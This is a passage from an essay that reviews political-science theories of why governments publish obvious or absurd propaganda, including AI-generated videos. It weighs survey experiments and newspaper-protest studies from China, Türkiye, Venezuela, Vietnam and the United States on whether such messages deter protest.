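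On the other hand, producing the message may never have been the difficult part. On Huang's account, it takes a strong state to impose a message on a whole country, and AI does little to make that easier. A government that orders every television channel to show an AI cartoon at seven in the evening shows about as much strength as it would with a hand-drawn one.

Synthetic media that is easy to make can therefore signal strength only if something else about it takes resources or carries risk. A government might make its broadcast compulsory, back it with real force, or accept a scandal, provided viewers see the scandal as a risk the leader chose to run. "Chipocalypse Now" could frighten people in Chicago because a president already has the power to send troops and federal agents. The same picture from an anonymous account would have been a film parody.

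Distribution also matters for the third step of Huang's argument. People watching a nightly broadcast on every channel can assume that their neighbours are seeing it too, but people who see a clip in a personalised feed cannot, unless it causes so much outrage that every news programme covers it. Journalists who report on an official AI video may therefore make its viewers aware that others have seen it.

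Disinformation that is cheap to produce does not necessarily persuade people. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that it will be hard to use AI to change public opinion durably at scale. This is a problem for threat models centred on deception, which often treat cheap production as the main danger. But it does not support the view that cheap fakes intimidate people instead.

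### Loyalty tests and big lies

A leader can also use an absurd claim to test followers' loyalty. In January 2017 Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, falsely claimed that Trump had drawn the largest inauguration crowds in American history. In the Miami Herald column *Lying for Trump is president's test of loyalty*, the economist Tyler Cowen offered an explanation based on what economists sometimes call "loyalty filters". If people are asked to do something outrageous or stupid, he argued, those who balk are not fully on the leader's side. A sensible request would not reveal this, because disloyal subordinates would carry it out too.

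Cowen adds that a subordinate who says something plainly untrue loses standing with the public, the press and colleagues, and so depends more on the leader and is less able to rebel. This dependence lasts as long as the damage to the subordinate's reputation. The filter is most useful when the leader knows least about the staff, so Cowen expects to see it with new hires and at the start of new governments. His column is an interpretation and gives no evidence that Trump planned any of this. Cowen allows that Trump may just have repeated tactics that had worked in business and the media.

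He also distinguishes the evasions of diplomats, who avoid flat statements that someone could refute, from the bald-faced lie, which he reads as a proclamation of power. A leader who tells a bald-faced lie shows journalists and opponents that their opinion does not count. Alienating them also reassures existing supporters that the leader will not abandon them for a broader coalition. This is a costly signal too, but what the leader loses is goodwill, and AI does not reduce that loss. The jet video's unpopularity, for example, let Trump's supporters see that he was willing to offend most of the country.

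Loyalty tests still work when AI makes lies easy to produce, for a similar reason. Making the video takes the leader almost no effort, but an official who reposts or defends it still damages their own reputation. AI may even make the tests more frequent, since a leader can produce a new absurd video every day. The tests would then become less informative, because disloyal officials will repost as readily as loyal ones once reposting is routine or can be dismissed as humour. A leader who still wants to tell them apart will have to ask for something more embarrassing.

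Philosophers have included loyalty tests in a wider account of "big lies", whose main examples are Hitler's lie about a Jewish plan for world domination and Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. They start by asking why a demagogue would tell an enormous lie when a small one is easier to believe, harder to refute and less damaging if it comes out.

The philosophers don't find the obvious explanations for why people believe big lies sufficient. People might believe a lie because it seems too outrageous for anyone to have made up, because it fits a conspiracy theory, or because repetition has made it familiar. The philosophers concede that repetition can make even absurd statements sound truer, but say that whether a statement is actually true still influences people's judgements more. They also think that most Trump voters are not devoted conspiracy theorists.

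Another theory is that many supporters recognise that a leader's claim is probably false but trust the leader, so they look for a non-literal meaning in it. They may hear a feeling they share, such as the sense that powerful people have cheated them. They may treat it like a coach's promise that the team will win if it keeps passing the ball, which good players act on without checking the odds. Or they may use it to justify a grudge they already held. On this view, the lie strengthens supporters' existing convictions and tests the leader's inner circle, who cannot believe it or safely deny it.

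In this account, the lie also makes the leader look powerful because opponents misunderstand the followers. Opponents take the claim literally, see millions of people endorse it and conclude that the leader can make followers believe anything. They would be less impressed if they knew that many of those followers meant something vaguer.

The non-literal reading of big lies is weakest in its claim about what supporters privately think. About two-thirds of Republicans profess to believe that the 2020 election was stolen. The philosophers who defend this reading consider it implausible that so many people sincerely believe something so poorly supported. They add that respondents in one study said events such as Joe Biden's inauguration would change their minds, but gave the same answers afterwards. Sincere, stubborn believers would do the same. A better test would offer money for correct answers.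 If most supporters then dropped the claim, the non-literal reading would look much stronger. If they kept it, big lies would be ordinary deception on a large scale, and a deception-centred threat model would cover them.

### Propaganda that persuades

Huang accepts that soft propaganda can persuade, and the best-known rival theory is based on persuasion. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) argue that today's dictators stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent, and depend less on force or ideology. Citizens cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what informed people say in independent media. If they conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they revolt. To stay in power, the dictator can invest in convincing propaganda, censor the media, buy off the informed elite or equip the police.

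Citizens who know that the state controls the news can still rationally believe some of it. In another invented example, times are good in half of all years. State television reports good news in every good year and in half of the bad ones, and viewers know this. After a report of good news, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a good year from one-half to two-thirds, because such reports are more common when times are good. If television reported good news every year, viewers would learn nothing from it, so propaganda in such models has to contain some truth to persuade anyone.

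*A Model of Censorship and Propaganda* argues that "propaganda must be believed to be effective". Outside sources of information make this harder, so governments have a reason to censor them. Wedeen says nearly the opposite about Syria, where the cult was powerful "in part, *because* it was unbelievable". Both could be right about different messages, since a state might use a credible news bulletin to win over doubters and a ridiculous poem to warn the rest.

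Repression may also explain why people stay at home. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a government that uses both censorship and repression, and limits its censorship so that it stays informed. Citizens with good reason to fear the police may keep quiet whatever is on television, so a researcher who finds heavy propaganda and few protests in the same country cannot assume that the propaganda prevented protests.

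### The reverse cargo cult

Obvious lies can help a government without being costly or frightening, according to the economist Konstantin Sonin. *The Reverse Cargo Cult* (Sonin, 2025) begins with Soviet elections, in which a single candidate officially won 99.9% of the vote on a 99.9% turnout. Voters knew the elections were a farce, but Sonin thinks the farce still helped the government because it led people to suppose that elections elsewhere were farcical too.

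In 1959, Sonin's father, then 17, visited the American National Exhibition in Moscow, which included a "typical" American kitchen with a dishwasher and an electric juicer. Soviet displays there had comparable appliances, which most visitors had never seen. Knowing that their own government's kitchen was fake, he and many others assumed that the American one was too.

The title turns round the popular story of islanders who build a wooden aeroplane in the hope that it will bring cargo. In the reverse version they notice that their wooden plane brings nothing and decide that Western planes must be wooden as well. (Some anthropologists object to the term "cargo cult" altogether, and Sonin acknowledges that it carries pejorative overtones.)

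In Sonin's model, citizens know that conditions at home are bad and must decide whether to replace their leader. Replacing him has a cost, *c*. The alternative leaders come from a pool that is either good, with a high share of competent people (*λ*-high), or poor, with a low share (*λ*-low). If *μ* is the probability that citizens give to the good pool, they keep the leader when

*μ* × *λ*-high + (1 − *μ*) × *λ*-low ≤ *c*.

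Citizens keep their leader when a newcomer is not likely enough to be competent to justify the trouble of replacing him. The leader therefore wants *μ* to be low. Good news from abroad raises *μ* because it is evidence that politicians can govern well. But the news comes from a foreign politician, and the citizens do not know how honest politicians are in general. If their own leader tells them that life is good when they can see that it is bad, they lower their estimate of all politicians' honesty and discount the foreign news.

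A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose citizens think a foreign country has a 50% chance of being well governed, that honest politicians report the truth and that dishonest ones always claim success. If citizens believe that 80% of politicians are honest, a foreign claim of success raises their estimate that the country is well governed from 50% to 83%. If their own leader's lie has cut that belief to 20%, the same claim raises their estimate only to 56%.

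Lying does not always help the leader. If conditions at home are already bad enough for citizens to replace him, good news from abroad only confirms their decision, and no lie reverses it. Lying helps when he does not know how hard citizens will find it to remove him, because anything that lowers their hopes for a successor then improves his chances of staying in power. The model also assumes that citizens see their own politicians as similar to foreign ones and lack independent information, so Sonin expects the effect to be weaker in democracies.

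He nevertheless applies the idea to a democratic debate. Candidate A makes a true and devastating accusation that voters cannot easily check. Candidate B replies with a wild accusation that everyone can see is false. Voters conclude that politicians lie, and they trust A less as well. B gains from a lie that nobody believes, without frightening anyone or showing any strength.

This mechanism fits some visible fakes better than the signalling theory does, because it works even when the lie costs little. A politician who constantly posts false AI videos might teach the public to dismiss genuine footage of his own misconduct. But viewers have to see the post as a lie. The sombrero video could lower trust in this way because it makes a false claim about healthcare. The jet video is a fantasy that asserts almost nothing, and viewers who took it as a joke would have no reason to think politicians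 less honest.

### How to tell the theories apart

One message could work in several of these ways at once, but the theories make different predictions. The table lists those predictions and the likely effect of cheap AI on each mechanism.

| Theory | Who learns what | Distinctive prediction | If AI makes the message cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as if | Citizens learn that everyone complies | People who must take part become more obedient than people who only watch, and one open refusal has a large effect | Little change, because forcing people to take part is still hard |
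| Costly signal | Citizens learn that the government is strong | People like the government less yet protest less, and the effect fades if they learn that a weak government could have done the same | The signal fades unless some other cost remains |
| Loyalty test | The leader learns who is loyal | Absurd claims cluster where the leader trusts subordinates least, whether or not the public notices | Tests are easier to set and just as costly to take |
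| Big lie | Opponents learn how many people will endorse anything | Supporters drop the claim when a wrong answer costs them money | Little change, because followers must still endorse it |
| Persuasion | Citizens come to think the government is competent | Support rises, and the gain disappears when people recognise the message as false | More messages, which help only if people believe them |
| Reverse cargo cult | Citizens learn that politicians lie | Trust in foreign and opposition politicians falls too, most of all where independent news is scarce | No loss of effect, since the lie need not be costly |

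Researchers could distinguish several of these theories by showing people an official AI video and asking about more than whether they believed it. If viewers supported the government less but thought it stronger and were less willing to protest, that would point to Huang's signaling theory. If they also trusted the opposition less and did not think the government stronger, Sonin's explanation would fit better. If only their support for the government fell, the video would merely have annoyed them.

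The same survey could miss a loyalty test, because the people being tested are a few dozen officials. To find one, researchers would have to record which officials repeated the claim, which kept quiet, and what happened to their careers afterwards.

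## Survey experiments on crude propaganda

Since 2016 political scientists have tested whether propaganda that fails to persuade people can still deter them from political action. Participants see either a randomly chosen message or something neutral, then answer the same questions, so a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the message. These experiments can show whether a message deters people without persuading them, which is the evidence that critics of deception-centred threat models need. But the messages were poems, editorials, photographs and videos that governments had published without generative AI, so the experiments cannot show whether an obvious fake has the same effect.

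### Three messages from China

Huang recruited 598 people in April 2016 through a Chinese website where users do small paid tasks, and gave them an anonymous survey hosted in the United States. The participants were younger and better educated than the Chinese population. One group read the poem idolising Xi Jinping, next to a photograph of the television network's slogan of absolute loyalty. Another read a state editorial attacking the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang in language that recalled the Cultural Revolution. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with that year's Spring Festival Gala, a New Year television show that Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed. The control group saw no propaganda.

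Participants then answered five questions about China and its government, including how responsive the government was and whether they would like to move abroad. Finally, Huang asked whether they would join a "collective walk", which Chinese internet users understand as code for a protest. He scaled every answer from 0 to 1 and added the five attitude answers into an index. The table shows the difference from the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

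| Message | Willingness to protest | Attitude index |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and slogan | −0.067 (0.034) | −0.313 (0.094) |
| Editorial against Ren | −0.084 (0.033) | −0.203 (0.093) |
| Gala report | −0.059 (0.034) | −0.053 (0.090) |
| All three together | −0.069 (0.028) | −0.188 (0.077) |

The combined estimate of the fall in willingness to protest is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.12. The average answer fell by about 7% of the length of the scale, which does not mean that 7% fewer people would march. The fall in the attitude index looks larger because the index adds up five answers. The average fall per question was just under 0.04, so the messages reduced willingness to protest more than they damaged opinions of the government.

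The gala report hardly changed anyone's opinions, but it reduced willingness to protest almost as much as the poem did. Huang argues that the state showed its power by getting away with an obvious exaggeration. However, the estimated effect of the gala report alone is of borderline statistical significance, and each group had only about 150 people.

Huang reports no outcome that measures how strong participants thought the state was. He asked beforehand whether China needs a strong government, but that question is about preferences. He therefore infers the signalling theory's central step, that a crude message leads people to believe the state is strong, from the fall in both approval and willingness to protest.

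Other explanations fit the same pattern. Ren had lost his microblogging account, so the editorial also showed what happens to critics, and it could have frightened readers even if they inferred nothing from its crudeness. Reading state propaganda might also have made participants more careful about what they admitted in a survey. But careful people would presumably have praised the government too, and these participants criticised it more and showed more interest in moving abroad. Caution could still explain part of the result, because admitting that you would protest is riskier than admitting that you are dissatisfied.

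Huang ruled out the possibility that the propaganda had won some people over, and that the rest would stay at home because they expected a smaller protest. No subgroup became more favourable to the government, whether he divided participants by education, political interest, national pride or belief in a strong government.

### Do people conclude that the state is strong?

Researchers ran another experiment in China in July and August 2018, with 895 internet users. Some watched a polished one-minute video about the country's achievements. Others read one of three state-media articles, which claimed that China's generosity in space should make foreigners feel ashamed, that China is the world's largest democracy, or that the whole world is reading Xi's book. Participants rated the government's ability to keep the country stable, which the researchers used to measure its perceived power, and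 said whether they would protest. They then guessed how an average person who had seen the same material would answer.

None of the four messages changed participants' own view of the government's power or made them less willing to protest, but participants thought other people would be less willing to protest. They also thought an average person would rate the government's ability to keep order 6.7 percentage points higher after seeing the propaganda, and would support the government 9.2 points more. Participants' own support rose by only 3.9 points.

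The researchers argue that this belief about others is itself a deterrent, as in Huang's theory. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits a message's effect into the part that works through an intermediate belief and the remainder. They estimated that expecting less protest from others made participants less willing to protest themselves. For the articles on space and Xi's book, the remainder made participants more willing to protest, and the two parts roughly cancelled out.

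This kind of analysis can be wrong even with random assignment. Participants answered for themselves before guessing about others, and people tend to assume that others resemble them, so those reluctant to protest may have guessed that everyone else was too. The researchers reversed the analysis to test whether people's own reluctance explained their guesses, and found no effect. Even so, the experiment provides better evidence for the common-knowledge part of Huang's theory than for the claim that propaganda makes people think the state is stronger. It also did not reproduce his main result, because willingness to protest did not fall overall. One possible reason is that some of the material was subtler than his, particularly the video, which the researchers describe as artistically appealing.

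Lutscher and Donnay (2025), in *A difficult test for hard propaganda*, report an online survey in Venezuela in which people compared and rated propaganda images and more neutral political images from Nicolás Maduro's government. Respondents thought the propaganda images conveyed more strength. The researchers had expected this to depend on whether respondents already considered the government strong or weak, but it did not. Respondents also said they were less willing to join protests, although their motivation to challenge the government increased.

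This is the most direct support for the signalling theory in any of these experiments, but the question measures how people read an image, and only indirectly what they believe about the government. Someone can agree that a picture of a leader among soldiers looks stronger than a picture of him at a meeting without concluding that his army is more powerful than they thought.

Official propaganda attacking protesters may send a clearer message. Trinh and Truong (2025), in *A Warning from Above*, surveyed 950 people in Vietnam and again used mediation analysis. They found that such propaganda may reduce support for protests mainly by changing people's beliefs about the government's intention and ability to punish, and less by making the protesters look illegitimate. *Propaganda as Protest Prevention* describes a similar experiment on environmental protests in China. Negative official labels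 changed people's willingness to protest without changing their view of the protests, though the effect depended on whether they supported the government.

Readers of this propaganda learned that the government was hostile to protesters, which they had reason to believe. So these two experiments are more relevant to open threats, such as the "Chipocalypse Now" post, than to absurd images that make no specific threat.

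The one clear null result comes from the United Arab Emirates. *The Effects of Authoritarian Iconography* presents a laboratory test of whether public images of rulers increase compliance with the state or support for it, and the researchers found no meaningful evidence that they do. According to Dolan (2016), in *Scientists investigate*, they flashed official portraits of the president subliminally to 123 adult residents. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, and the journal accepted the article before they collected data, so publication did not depend on the result.

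That makes it a poor test of signalling. People who do not notice a portrait cannot use it to judge the state's power or think about who else has seen it. The sample was also small. Even if the researchers had split it into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only effects of about half a standard deviation or more (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person). The effect on protest in Huang's experiment was about half that size.

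### Türkiye before and during an election

Lutscher and colleagues tested government videos in Türkiye during a calm period and again during a fierce presidential campaign. In the first round, from late November to late December 2022, 2,312 people watched either a three-minute government video or a slideshow of nature scenes. The video linked the battle of Gallipoli to the failed coup of July 2016 and praised a nation united against traitors. The second round, between 17 April and 9 May 2023, had 3,974 participants. It kept the first video and added another that set scenes from Turkish history, including a battle of 1071, to a nationalist march.

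The researchers counted anyone who said they were unlikely to vote for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as an opponent, slightly more than half of each sample. Lutscher and colleagues found a deterrent effect of six to seven percentage points among opponents in Venezuela in 2020 and in Türkiye in 2022. The effect fell to zero during the 2023 campaign.

In both rounds, the videos made opponents angrier, by 0.45 to 0.50 standard deviations, and more anxious, by 0.21 to 0.47. The researchers had predicted that anger would push opponents towards protest and that anxiety would hold them back. Their mediation analysis supported the prediction about anger but found no consistent effect through anxiety. The deterrence in 2022 may therefore have come from something the researchers did not measure, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect the role of anxiety.

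Opponents who watched a video were also much more likely to suspect that the government was running the survey. In 2022, 50% thought so, compared with 16% of opponents who saw nature scenes, and in 2023 the figures were 61% and 19%. People who suspect this have a good reason to deny any wish to protest. But suspicion was most common in 2023, when the deterrent effect disappeared, so it does not explain the results well. The researchers also found similar effects among participants who suspected the government and those who did not.

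The videos strengthened even opponents' sense of belonging to society, perhaps because the patriotic history appealed to people who disliked the president. Government supporters also felt a stronger sense of belonging after watching and, in 2022, were more willing to post pro-government messages. A threat model that covers only deceived or frightened viewers would omit this effect on supporters, which matters because governments can use enthusiastic supporters to fill the streets.

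### Unrest in China and the United States

The Turkish result suggests that propaganda deters less when the opposition is already active. *Twisted tongue* tests this in China, where protests against the "zero-COVID" policy had broken out in late 2022 and the government had abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. That December, 3,314 people read excerpts from the state news agency. One group read a harshly worded order to reopen the country. Another read the same order after reading Xi's demand, from the month before, for unwavering commitment to zero-COVID. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky. The researchers then asked participants whether they would protest if their area went into a seven-day lockdown.

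Contradictory orders reduced willingness to protest by 0.230 on a seven-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's length. The reopening order alone reduced it by 0.088, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the contradiction displayed power, as absurd official claims did in Wedeen's account of Syria. The reopening order alone made participants more likely to think that protesting against a local lockdown was justified, since the central government seemed to be on their side.

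That explanation is plausible, but the 0.142-point gap between the two effects may be due to chance, since the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.09. The evidence is stronger that some heavy-handed propaganda still deterred people during a crisis, though less than in 2016. Gentler messages that cited medical experts had no effect on willingness to protest, and when they contradicted each other, participants rated the government's handling of COVID lower.

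The only test in a democracy took place in the United States from 12 to 16 June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. It had a sample of 1,019 adults and used three photographs that the White House or Donald Trump had posted on social media.

Each participant saw two of three photographs side by side, chose the one that made the administration look stronger and the one more appropriate for a press release, and rated how willing each made them to join an anti-government protest. One photograph showed Trump walking in front of the White House with his inner circle, including General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer. The White House photographer took it on 1 June, the day Trump posed with a Bible outside St John's Church. Another showed him giving a speech to security forces. The third, for comparison, showed him at his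 desk in the Oval Office.

Trump's supporters thought both propaganda photographs looked stronger than the desk photograph, and no less appropriate. His opponents thought the speech to security forces looked stronger than the desk photograph but less appropriate, and they rated the administration as weak in all three. Both propaganda photographs made opponents more willing to protest, by 8% of the scale for the walk and 5% for the speech, even though the speech looked stronger to them than the desk photograph.

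| Place and date | Participants | Message | Perceived strength of the state | Willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016 | 598 | Poem, editorial or gala report | Not measured | Down 7 points |
| China, 2018 | 895 | Video or one of three articles | Own view unchanged; others expected to see more strength | No overall change |
| China, December 2022 | 3,314 | Harsh orders on COVID | Not measured | Down 4 points if contradictory; otherwise no clear change |
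| Venezuela, 2020 | Online respondents | Images projecting power | Images look stronger than neutral ones | Down 6–7 points among opponents |
| Vietnam, published 2025 | 950 | Attacks on protesters | Beliefs about intention and ability to punish shift | Lower support for protests |
| Türkiye, 2022 | 2,312 | Patriotic video | Video seen as a display of strength | Down 6–7 points among opponents |
| Türkiye, 2023 | 3,974 | Either of two patriotic videos | Videos seen as displays of strength | No clear change among opponents |
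| United States, June 2020 | 1,019 | Photographs of Trump | Speech to security forces looks stronger than desk photograph | Up 5–8 points among opponents |
| UAE, published 2016 | 123 | Subliminal portraits | Not the outcome tested | Not the outcome tested; compliance and support unchanged |

A "point" in the table is one hundredth of the length of the answer scale. The designs differ too much to rank the countries exactly. In particular, American participants rated two pictures side by side, which may have encouraged them to express a contrast, although the researchers checked and found no sign that this altered the results.

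### Why fear of punishment may decide the outcome

The usual explanation for the American result is that opponents of a government in a democracy can protest without expecting severe punishment. An invented example shows how this could reverse the effect of the same picture. Suppose that a successful protest is worth *B* to someone, that joining a failed one costs them *C*, and that they think the chance of success is *p*. Suppose also that expressing their anger is worth *A*. The value of joining is then

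*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* + *A*.

A display of power lowers *p*, because it makes the government look harder to beat, and raises *A*, because it makes opponents angry. Suppose *B* is 10, and a picture reduces *p* from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises *A* from 0 to 2. In a country where a failed protest leads to prison, so that *C* is 20, the value of joining falls from −8 to −9. In a country where failure goes unpunished, so that *C* is 0, it rises from 4 to 5. The picture therefore deters protest in the first country and encourages it in the second, although it changes people's confidence and anger by the same amount in both. With these numbers, the effect changes direction when *C* is 10.

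The example can also fit the Turkish campaign. People who see large opposition rallies have better evidence of crowd size than a government video provides, so the video should lower *p* by less. If *p* fell only to 0.33, with *C* still at 20, the drop in confidence and the rise in anger would almost cancel out, and a survey would find no change.

There are other explanations. Turkish voters may have seen so many similar videos during the campaign that one more gave them no new information. Some wary opponents may also have stayed out of the 2023 survey. And the American study took place when protesters had already filled the streets, so researchers cannot tell how much of the increase came from the country being a democracy and how much from the protests. An experiment in a democracy during a quiet month would help separate the two.

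Evidence from Zimbabwe links fear to lower dissent more directly. Lauren Young's *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018) describes an experiment with 671 opposition supporters, some of whom did an exercise that made them mildly afraid while others did a neutral one. Fear reduced both the dissent that participants said they would engage in and a behavioural measure of dissent. Stanford FSI's *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* (2016), the announcement of a talk about the experiment, reports a fall of 14–23% in the behavioural measure. Frightened participants also became more pessimistic and less willing to take risks. In the terms of the example, they probably thought success less likely and gave more weight to the consequences of failure.

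Young's experiment is unusual in this group because it measured behavior. But it used an exercise designed to frighten participants, not propaganda. A citizen who scrolls past an official image may feel little or none of that fear.

Even real repression does not always silence people. In *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, LeBas and Young compared how Zimbabweans' intentions changed over the months around the 2018 election. Repression near their homes made opposition supporters and nonpartisans more willing to protest. LeBas and Young describe the election as a moment of uncertainty for most citizens, which fits the idea that a show of force deters best when people already expect the government to win.

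### Followers who endorse obvious falsehoods

The protest experiments concern people a government wants to keep at home, but an obvious falsehood may also rally a government's followers. *Endorsing easily disproved lies acts as a psychological "power move" for some* (Stein and Rutchick, 2025) summarises surveys of 5,535 people in eight countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The surveys asked how far people agreed with statements such as "Following coronavirus prevention guidelines means you have backed down." People who saw prevention as a contest of strength in this way were the most likely to believe false claims about the virus, such as that 5G networks cause it. This mindset predicted such beliefs better than political views or thinking style did.

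Stein and Rutchick suggest that for these people, standing by a false claim shows independence, especially when the claim is easy to disprove, and that a fact-checker who corrects them looks weak for having reacted. If that is right, corrections would do little against a politician's absurd posts, at least among this part of the audience. It would also help explain why loyalty tests can attract volunteers as well as people who comply out of fear.

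The surveys do not establish this, however. They show only a correlation, since nobody assigned the mindset at random. More seriously, the outcome they measured was belief in misinformation, which can be sincere. Someone who sincerely thinks that 5G causes COVID-19 and that health officials are lying would also feel that following the guidelines meant backing down, but would be an ordinary victim of deception. As with the claim of a stolen election, paying people for correct answers would help to identify the sincere believers.

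Most participants did not hold the mindset, which was correlated with authoritarian attitudes, including support for autocratic government. So even if Stein and Rutchick are right, their theory would describe a minority of followers and would not explain how the wider public reacts to an official falsehood.

### From one message to a stream of AI images

Apart from Young's behavioural measure, the protest results are based on what people said they would do. These stated intentions may overstate the effect, because it is easier to say in a survey that you won't protest than to abandon friends on the day of a march. Researchers have a good reason to ask about intentions, since encouraging or discouraging real protest in an authoritarian country could put participants in danger. For ethical reasons, the Turkish researchers also excluded videos with explicit violence or threats, which might have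 frightened people more.

Participants also saw propaganda only once or twice and answered immediately afterwards, whereas in real life people see it for years. Repetition might strengthen the effect, as Wedeen's account of Syria implies, or people might learn to ignore it, and such brief experiments provide little evidence about either possibility. Nearly all of Huang's participants were probably already familiar with state propaganda, and he thinks earlier exposure to the messages made his estimates too small.

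Applying these findings to AI raises a different problem, because several of the messages recorded real displays of power. Milley did walk with Trump, and police officers lost none of their authority by listening to him. The national broadcaster in Huang's photograph had put up a slogan of submission, and Ren had lost his account. A visibly fake image of a president among soldiers is no evidence that any soldiers were there. This difference may matter a great deal in Venezuela, where images highlighting military support were especially effective at reducing willingness to protest.

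None of the experiments varied how much money or effort a message seemed to require, even though Huang's theory depends on this factor and AI changes it most. Researchers could show one group a genuine photograph of a leader with troops and a second group a labeled AI version. They could show a third group the same labeled version and tell them that every television channel had to broadcast it. If only the genuine photograph reduced willingness to protest, the intimidation would come from its record of real power. If the version shown to the third group also reduced it, forced broadcasting would be enough to make a known fake intimidating.

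## State newspapers, threats and protest records

To study whether propaganda prevents protests, researchers can compare what governments published over many years with the protests that were recorded. They then do not have to rely on what volunteers say they would do after seeing one message. But real propaganda is not assigned at random, so they need another way to separate its effect from everything else going on at the time. Most of their evidence also concerns threats and praise, not falsehoods that everyone sees through, so it is more informative about intimidation in general than about visible fakes.

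### Students in compulsory political courses

Chinese universities require courses in ideology and politics, which most students dislike and think useless for their careers. For his 2015 article, Huang surveyed students who had taken several semesters of these courses. Only 8.0% said they had studied even somewhat actively, according to the blog post *Propaganda as Signaling*. The others listened casually or not at all, crammed before exams or skipped classes.

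Because the courses were compulsory, Huang had no unexposed group. He measured exposure by how much of the material glorifying the Communist Party each student could recall, and he compared students of similar academic standing, family income and Party membership. Students who remembered more were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to believe the government was strong at maintaining social control and less willing to take part in dissent. In his 2016 experiment, Huang had not asked people how strong they thought the state was, so the student survey supplies that missing step in his argument.

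The result is still a correlation. Huang reasons that among students of equal academic standing, differences in recall come mostly from chance and personal quirks, so they are almost like random differences in exposure to propaganda. But a student who pays attention in a course that everyone finds useless may be unusually obedient or cautious, and would therefore avoid protests anyway. Grades reflect only part of that difference.

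Recall of the course content is also an odd measure for a signalling theory. On Huang's account, knowing that the government can make every student enrol deters people, and someone who skipped every lecture still knows that. The theory therefore gives no clear reason why remembering the content should matter, unless attending the lectures makes the government's power more vivid.

### Threats in the *Workers' Daily*

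In *Propaganda and Protest*, a chapter of their book *Propaganda in Autocracies*, the political scientists Carter and Carter (2023) estimate that when Chinese state propaganda doubles its references to "stability" or "harmony", the number of protests over the following week halves. Many Chinese readers understand these harmless-sounding words as code for repression. "Stability" recalls Deng Xiaoping's response to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, "Stability overrides everything", and people joke that someone the authorities have detained or censored has "been harmonised".

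The researchers collected 164,707 articles published between 2009 and 2016 in the *Workers' Daily*, a state-run newspaper for ordinary urban workers. On an average day, the newspaper used "stability" 8.5 times and "harmony" 8.9 times. The researchers took their protest data from records that the researcher Manfred Elfstrom and China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that campaigns for workers' rights, had compiled from news reports and social media. The records include about 20 strikes and protests in a typical week.

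A simple comparison of threats with protests shows almost no relationship. The government issues threats when it expects trouble, so threats and unrest rise together, which can hide any deterrent effect. Similarly, if a city sends out more ambulances on days with more accidents, comparing ambulance numbers with deaths might not show that ambulances save lives.

To get round this problem, the researchers used an *instrument*, a factor that raises or lowers the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. They chose four anniversaries linked to separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang, two regions in China's far west with large ethnic minorities. In the seven days around each anniversary, the newspaper was four times as likely as usual to publish an article about maintaining social stability. The newspaper carries the same content nationwide, so factory workers on the east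 coast saw the same threats, although nothing there had prompted them. If protests on the east coast fell after those dates, the threats are a plausible cause.

This reasoning works only if the anniversaries affect distant protests through propaganda and in no other way. It would fail, for example, if police everywhere went on alert on those days, or if would-be protesters elsewhere knew the dates and kept their heads down. The researchers made several checks:

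- They excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and seven other provinces where the dates might matter, including Beijing. The remaining provinces hold 88.5% of China's population.
- They surveyed 1,000 people in November 2018 and dropped anyone who took long enough to have looked up the answers. Of the 521 who remained, almost none could date the separatist anniversaries, though most knew the major holidays. Few of 85 Chinese undergraduates in California could date them either.
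- They found that the authorities were no more likely to repress a protest in the remaining provinces around the anniversaries than at other times.

These checks make a nationwide police alert unlikely, but online censorship is harder to rule out. If censors deleted more posts across the country around the anniversaries, fewer protests would reach the records even if just as many took place. The researchers calculated that another effect of the anniversaries would have to be fairly large to erase their result, but a rise in censorship could in principle be that large.

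The headline claim that doubling the use of the two words halves protests also goes well beyond what the anniversaries did. They raised the use of those words by only 14–26%, which on the study's own figures implies roughly 8–15% fewer protests over the following week. Extending that result to a doubling assumes that every further reference prevents as many protests as the one before it. It's safer to say that somewhat more threatening coverage seems to have prevented a modest share of protests.

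Huang (2024) raises a more basic doubt in his review of *Propaganda in Autocracies*, which is that few people now read the *Workers' Daily*. Its posts on Weibo, a microblogging site, often get no comments at all, while those of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, routinely get hundreds or thousands. Carter and Carter partly answer this by noting that the *Workers' Daily* reports a circulation of 960,000, that some local governments order workplaces to subscribe or to pin it on notice boards, and that the Party coordinates content across state media. The newspaper would then be a gauge of threats that readers saw elsewhere. But in that case the estimate is for state media as a whole, and nobody can say how much any single outlet or article contributes.

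### Praise, threats and falsehoods

The *Workers' Daily* study concerns threats, and an explicit threat works only if people believe it. A worker who reads about "stability" and stays home has concluded that the police may come. The message does not need to contain anything false. The finding therefore supports the view that official messages can intimidate people without winning them over, but it does not show that an obvious lie has the same effect. Like the Vietnamese experiment, it is more relevant to open threats such as "Chipocalypse Now" than to the jet video.

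Praise comes closer to the crude propaganda in Huang's theory. Carter and Carter also compared state newspapers across many autocracies and found that the odds of a protest are lower on the day after a spike in praise for the government. They report a 10% fall in the odds, which would reduce a 20% chance of a protest on a given day to about 18%. An earlier version of the analysis, in Carter and Carter's *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021), found a larger and longer-lasting effect.

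| | 2021 article | 2023 book |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 59 |
| Newspaper articles | Over 4 million | Over 8 million |
| Fall in the odds of protest the next day | 15% | 10% |
| Time for the effect to halve | 5–10 days | 2–5 days |

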